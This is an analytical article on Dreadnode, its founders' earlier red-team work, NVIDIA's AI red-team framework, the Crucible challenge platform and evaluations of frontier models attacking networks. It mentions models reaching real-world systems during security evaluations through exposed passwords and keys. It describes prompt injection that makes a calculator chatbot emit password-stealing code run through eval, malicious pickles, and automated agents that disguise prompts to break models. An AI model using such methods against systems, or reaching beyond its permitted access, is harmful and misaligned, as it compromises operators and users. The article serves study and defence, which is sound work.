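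Pearce and Severi advised attackers to build up materials for future operations. They recommended collecting the kinds of data attackers expect to use, such as Office macros and PowerShell scripts, and keeping every altered input that works. They also recommended saving any models the attackers train, and saving the settings for each attack to "lower costs long-term". Silent Break's red teams had similarly kept and reused their own malware, but much of the material Pearce and Severi described would be data.

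In the talk, Pearce and Severi also warned that saving an altered picture as a JPEG may ruin the attack, because JPEG compression discards fine detail that the attack may depend on. They insisted that the attacks "aren't 'futuristic'". This is compatible with Pearce's doubts on the podcast, since an attack can be practical before many criminals use it.

Around the same time, Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) warned that relying too much on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice". Microsoft wanted companies to examine the whole process of developing and running an AI system. Pearce's next team organised its work in a similar way.

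### NVIDIA's framework

Pearce had moved to NVIDIA by 2022. NVIDIA's author page lists him as a "Senior Security Researcher", while a later SANS biography lists him as "AI Red Team Lead" at both Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA. Documents from the time confirm the Microsoft title. NVIDIA's page is the better source for his formal title there, though he may have led the team in practice or received a promotion not shown on the page.

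In 2023 Pearce and his colleague Joseph Lucas published an introduction to the team's methods. NVIDIA sorts the possible consequences of a flaw into three kinds of risk. Technical risk means an attacker could use the flaw to compromise a system. Reputational risk means a model's behaviour could reflect badly on the company. Compliance risk means the company could break a rule and face a fine or lose business. One flaw can involve all three, for example if an attacker steals customer data and the company has to report the breach.

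The framework also divides a model's life into eight stages: planning, collecting data, processing it, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and retirement. Each stage depends on the one before, so an attacker who changes the training data may affect every later stage. NVIDIA recommends separate access controls for different stages to keep a break-in from spreading.

A red team then examines the system in four phases. Different specialists can handle the phases, although NVIDIA preferred to have all the skills on one team or neighbouring teams.

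| Assessment phase | What the team looks for | Who has the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Which systems exist and how to reach them | Offensive security staff |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Ordinary software and network flaws | Offensive security staff |
| Model vulnerabilities | Extraction, evasion, inversion, membership inference and poisoning | Machine-learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Harmful uses, bias, and models that do not suit their setting | Responsible-AI staff |

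One of NVIDIA's examples shows why combining these skills helps. Some programs take text written by a language model and pass it to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. In a hypothetical case, a company's chatbot does calculations. A user asks for 15% of 80, the model writes `0.15 * 80`, and the program passes this to `eval`, which returns 12.

An attacker could instead ask the chatbot to ignore the calculation and write code that prints the server's passwords. This is prompt injection, in which text from a user overrides the developer's instructions. If the model writes that code, the program runs it.

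Nobody knows how to completely remove the model's tendency to follow an attacker's instructions, but running its output as code is an ordinary software flaw that programmers can fix. They could accept only numbers and arithmetic signs, or run the code on an isolated machine that holds no secrets. Either measure would protect the passwords even if the model still followed the attacker's instructions. A machine-learning researcher working alone might spend weeks trying to make the model refuse, and a conventional tester might never think of the model as a source of hostile code.

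Another example is the pickle, a Python file format that many developers use to store models. Opening a malicious pickle can run an attacker's code, much like the malicious object in Landers's attack on Azure. NVIDIA suggests allowing pickles during development and converting models to a safer format, such as ONNX, before deployment. A complete ban would be safer, but NVIDIA accepts that security often involves compromises.

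The post ends with practice scenarios for teams to discuss. In one, a monitoring system detects somebody sending a well-known dataset to a model. Pearce and Landers had done this in their 2019 attack on Proofpoint, using the Enron emails, a large public collection.

NVIDIA offers the framework as a way to organise work and does not present evidence that teams find more flaws with it.

### Teaching and contests

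The NVIDIA team turned its methods into a two-day class at Black Hat USA in August 2023, with more than 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides. Students began with NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers, and progressed to attacks on large language models, using code they could later adapt at work. NVIDIA reported that many students asked how likely such attacks were and how much damage they could do. The team replied that people got past machine-learning security products every day, but gave no figures. It also found that most of the organisations represented were only starting to use and secure machine learning. NVIDIA scheduled another class for Black Hat Europe that December.

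Pearce also helped run contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He was on the steering committee of the AI Village, the conference's AI security community, and SANS credits him with co-designing and hosting its "capture the flag" competition. Players in these contests break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text, which they submit for points. Pearce wrote about one of the competitions for NVIDIA, and Dreadnode later offered its own practice challenges through Crucible.

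## The founding of Dreadnode and the case for AI-based attack tools

Pearce and Landers probably started Dreadnode in the second half of 2023. Pearce was still publishing for NVIDIA in the middle of that year, but the founders could have registered the company before he left, so an earlier date is possible. Dreadnode was operating by 16 February 2024. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Dreadnode staff, analyses data from the company's practice platform, Crucible, starting on that date.

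In their interview with Decibel, the founders say they had watched Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google face growing pressure to push AI forward. Each advance created more demand for tests of what the new systems could do in a real attack. They also believed that if they did not explore AI's uses in attacks, "someone else will", probably with worse intentions.

### When the founders became convinced

The founders say that the arrival of GPT-1 and GPT-2, after the early experiments at Silent Break, made AI's future in offensive security "immediately obvious".

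The dates do not fit this order very well. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018 and the first version of GPT-2 in February 2019. Pearce wrote about his sandbox detector in November 2018, and he and Landers gave their DerbyCon talk in September 2019. Much of the work that supposedly came before the language models therefore came after them. The founders may have seen the potential of language models at the time, but the experiments they advertised were of an older kind, and none of the techniques in the talk's abstract requires a model like GPT-2.

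They also credit the "seemingly unlimited compute" that came with NVIDIA's challenge to solve a very hard problem. This is a more plausible immediate cause, because Pearce worked at NVIDIA until shortly before Dreadnode appeared. The founders do not say which problem they chose or what came of it.

### Crucible, Strikes and Spyglass

Dreadnode's first platform was Crucible, a free set of challenges for practising attacks on AI systems. Each challenge runs as a separate program. Players can type into a chat page or send requests from code, and Crucible supplies example code. They look for hidden text and submit it, as in the DEF CON contests. Event organisers used Crucible at Black Hat and at GovTech Singapore in 2024.

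By the time of the Decibel interview, the founders counted thousands of participants and about 10 million "data points", a term they did not define. Mulla and colleagues counted only 214,271 attempts on Crucible's language-model challenges over 13 months, so most of the 10 million presumably came from elsewhere. Some may have come from image-classifier challenges, where a single attack can take thousands of queries.

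In early 2025 Dreadnode raised $14 million in a Series A, usually a young company's first large funding round. SecurityWeek lists the investors as Decibel, Next Frontier Capital, Sands Capital, Indie VC and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The funding database StartupIntros (2025) dates the announcement to 1 February, though the day may be a placeholder used because only the month was known.

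The money was for developing and selling two new products, Strikes and Spyglass. With Strikes, customers can train AI agents to carry out attacks in simulated scenarios and measure how well they do. Spyglass probes AI systems that a customer has already deployed, including language models and image classifiers, for weaknesses such as prompt injection.

Dreadnode wants customers to build their own attack tools with its platform. Craig says in *The Frontlines of Offensive AI Security*, a podcast episode with Pearce and his colleague Brad Palm, that the company contrasts this approach with "AI-in-a-box" startups, whose customers cannot see how the product works. Landers and Pearce had encouraged the same independence in Dark Side Ops. Dreadnode also hosts Offensive AI Con, a conference in San Diego.

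The company's main published work of 2026 is the agent that Dheekonda and colleagues built for testing AI systems. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks attacks, runs them, scores the responses and writes a report. Besides its attacks, it has more than 450 ways of rewording or disguising a prompt and more than 130 ways of scoring a response. It works on older classifiers as well as chatbots.

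Dheekonda and colleagues, including Pearce, criticise Counterfit, Pearce's tool from Microsoft, for requiring too much expertise. With Counterfit, Pearce no longer had to script each attack, but five years later they argue that choosing and configuring attacks from a library also takes too long.

In their case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025. About 85% of the attacks succeeded, and no human wrote any code. This is good evidence that the agent is convenient, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against a newer or better-defended model.

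### The founding argument

The founders' case for Dreadnode, as they put it to Decibel, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will change much of an attacker's work.
2. Hostile users will develop AI for attacks whatever anyone else does.
3. Defenders learn from offence, because understanding an attack sooner lets them detect and stop it sooner.
4. Defenders therefore need attack tools built around AI.

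There is good evidence that AI is changing at least the pace and cost of attackers' work. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that AI will probably not change what attackers want but is "highly likely" to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

Hostile use of AI is also well documented. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). That warning is about people using AI to attack ordinary computer systems. When Pearce said in 2021 that attackers were not yet paying much attention to machine learning, he was talking about attacks on models.

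The premise about defenders learning from offence is harder to assess. Finding a weakness does not fix it, and the people who fix it have to keep the business running at the same time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a blog post in which Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon starts from a maxim by the security researcher Halvar Flake that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones are political. For example, an AI agent that finds 50 flaws in a hospital's network may be little help if nobody has permission to take the affected machines offline.

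Still, defenders can act quickly when they have to. Martin also reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June 2026, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about frontier AI. No comparable rise in attacks had appeared by late September.

The conclusion is also too broad if it is meant to cover every defender. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in the recent attacks were new, and that the organisations most at risk were failing to do the basics. A company that hasn't installed last year's security updates can do so without first paying for a test with AI attack tools. The argument is stronger for cloud providers, AI developers and others that have already fixed the obvious problems.

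### Attacking AI: the Crucible study

Mulla and colleagues, who included both founders, used Crucible to compare people who automated their attacks with people who worked by hand. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges involving language models, from February 2024 to March 2025. Only about 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

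The main comparison counts each user's whole effort at one challenge as a single case. Of the 6,627 cases, 347 (5.2%) involved some automation.

| How the user worked | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by hand | 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Partly by hand, partly automated | 187 | 63.1% |
| Entirely automated | 160 | 76.9% |

Mulla and colleagues combined the mixed and fully automated cases to get their main result, a 69.5% success rate for automation compared with 47.6% for manual work.

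The users did not say whether they worked manually or used automation, so the researchers had to infer it. They split each user's activity into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had 10 or fewer requests. A trained classifier picked out suspicious sessions from the rest, and two language models reviewed them. If either model detected signs of automation, the researchers counted the session as automated.

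These rules mix up automation with persistence. They count someone who types three prompts and leaves as a manual failure, and someone who keeps going for 1,500 requests as an automated user. The average automated session had 472.5 attempts and the average manual one had 8, so part of the gap probably reflects how long people kept trying. The rules can also understate automation's success, because a script that finds the answer on its eighth request counts as a manual success.

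Users also chose their own methods. People who can write an attack script probably know more about security than the average visitor, and might have done better by hand too. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge another selection effect, that people rarely automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes. This helps explain why successful manual users were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for those who automated.

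The difficulty of the challenges cannot explain the whole difference. Automated users had a higher success rate than other users on 25 of the 30 challenges. Some of those comparisons include only one or two automated users, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

Automation probably helps, but by less than the 22-point gap suggests. A better test would randomly assign users to work by hand or with a script and give both groups the same amount of time. Dreadnode sells automation, so an outside replication would also be useful. Because "automated" here included simple methods such as trying every possibility in turn, the study supports using software to attack AI systems, but not necessarily software that uses AI.

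### Attacking with AI

Dreadnode tested AI attackers more directly in June 2025. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 70 Crucible challenges to a range of language models. Each model received the same instructions and starter code as a human player and could write and run Python for up to 100 steps. Most models had ten tries at each challenge. Crucible checked the hidden text, so nobody had to judge whether an attack had worked.

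Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its runs. The leading models were better at prompt injection than at model inversion or at exploiting the software around a model. Dawson and colleagues also reported that models finished in minutes what took people hours or days. This comparison may overstate the models' speed advantage, because the human times in the earlier Crucible study included breaks. Almost all the challenges were public and the agents had internet access, so some models might also have found published solutions.

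Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The institute then built harder networks with the NCSC's advice. The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. This makes it more realistic than most practice networks, where a player knows the designer has left a route to find. In December 2026, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s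 GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. That is far less than the fees Silent Break's clients had paid.

Some conditions made the task easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so users of the public versions should not expect the same results. A setup error also gave the models a head start. No security team was watching the network, so the models did not have to stay hidden.

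Real systems have their own weaknesses, though, and attackers often don't need anything as difficult as Zero Energy. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

In the Decibel interview, the founders predicted that AI agents would soon run entire attacks, from writing the phishing campaign to gaining higher privileges. Zero Energy covers only part of that sequence, but it strongly supports the prediction. The NCSC also took the result seriously. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. A week earlier, the agency had said that the tools in recent real attacks gave criminals no new capability.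 Both statements can be true because the criminals mostly used cheap open models or resold access, while the institute tested the best models available with their safeguards off.

### Whether the tools help attackers

When Decibel asked how Dreadnode dealt with the risk of criminals using its attack tools, the founders replied that attack and defence would both become autonomous and that well-meaning people should have these capabilities. They compared AI to Win32, the Windows programming interface, which developers can use to write hospital software or ransomware.

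The founders explained why they think the tools should exist, but not how Dreadnode would keep criminals from getting them. They did not mention vetting customers, limiting features or watching for misuse. Pearce had given a similar answer about Counterfit in 2021.

Attacks in 2026 make the objection more serious. According to the NCSC, people used "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed for red teams, to attack organisations in several sectors. The agency named one, Artex, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

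Dreadnode can reply that withholding one company's tools would make little difference when attackers already have others. The NCSC's remark about capability supports this. But the agency also said that the wide availability of such frameworks, together with cheap models, was helping to make attacks less expensive. A tool that adds nothing new can still do harm by making a familiar attack cheaper. Dreadnode's defence is also weaker if it releases a tool before others do or makes one easier to use, and ease of use is the main selling point of its 2026 agent. The agent's underlying toolkit is open source, which limits the company's control over who runs it.

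The risk varies between products. A practice challenge in Crucible teaches an intruder something but gives no access to anyone's network. A training environment like Strikes could produce better attack agents, so the company's choice of customers matters more there.

### Whether general models make specialist tools unnecessary

GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, broke into Zero Energy, which suggests that a library of attacks built by specialists may soon be worth very little. General-purpose models are also improving quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows that success on hard challenges in one set of tests on real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, although neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

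Established security firms are already building on OpenAI's models. TrustedSec announced in October 2026 that it planned to use them in its consulting, and SpecterOps (2026) announced in November that it would bring OpenAI's offensive tools to its own customers. Both firms still have a role because someone has to agree on the rules with a client, check the findings and explain what to fix. TrustedSec promised to keep its practitioners' judgment central.

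Dreadnode could similarly put each new model inside its own products. Dawson and colleagues point out that an agent's results depend on both the model and its harness, the code and tools around the model. A good harness may therefore keep some value as models improve. But a stronger model may depend less on its harness and can write its own attack code.

The case for specialist testing is stronger. A customer who wants to know whether a new model can break into a network needs a realistic network, a fair scoring method and controls against cheating. Better models make these tests more necessary and harder to design, because they soon solve the old ones. Dreadnode offers Strikes for this work, but it has competition here too, from Irregular, which tests models for security risks, and the AI Security Institute, which built Zero Energy.

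### Larger rivals

Some of Dreadnode's competitors have raised much more money. Armadin's law firm, Cooley, announced in *Armadin Secures $189.9 Million in Seed and Series A* (2026) that the company, which is developing an AI attacker, raised $189.9 million in its first two rounds. That is more than 13 times Dreadnode's Series A. Townsend reported in *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform* (2026) that Hadrian, an Amsterdam company that sells autonomous attack testing, raised $40 million in October 2026 and has raised $65 million in total.

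These sums show that investors expect companies to buy AI-based attack tools. They also let Armadin and Hadrian hire more engineers and pay for more computing than Dreadnode could with $14 million. But they are poor evidence of how well the tools work. Armadin's backers invested early in its life and may have been betting largely on its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, whose previous company, Mandiant, sold for $1 billion. Dreadnode also raised its money a year earlier, when AI agents were much less capable and the market was probably smaller. In-Q-Tel invested in both Dreadnode and Armadin, so at least one investor saw a use for both.
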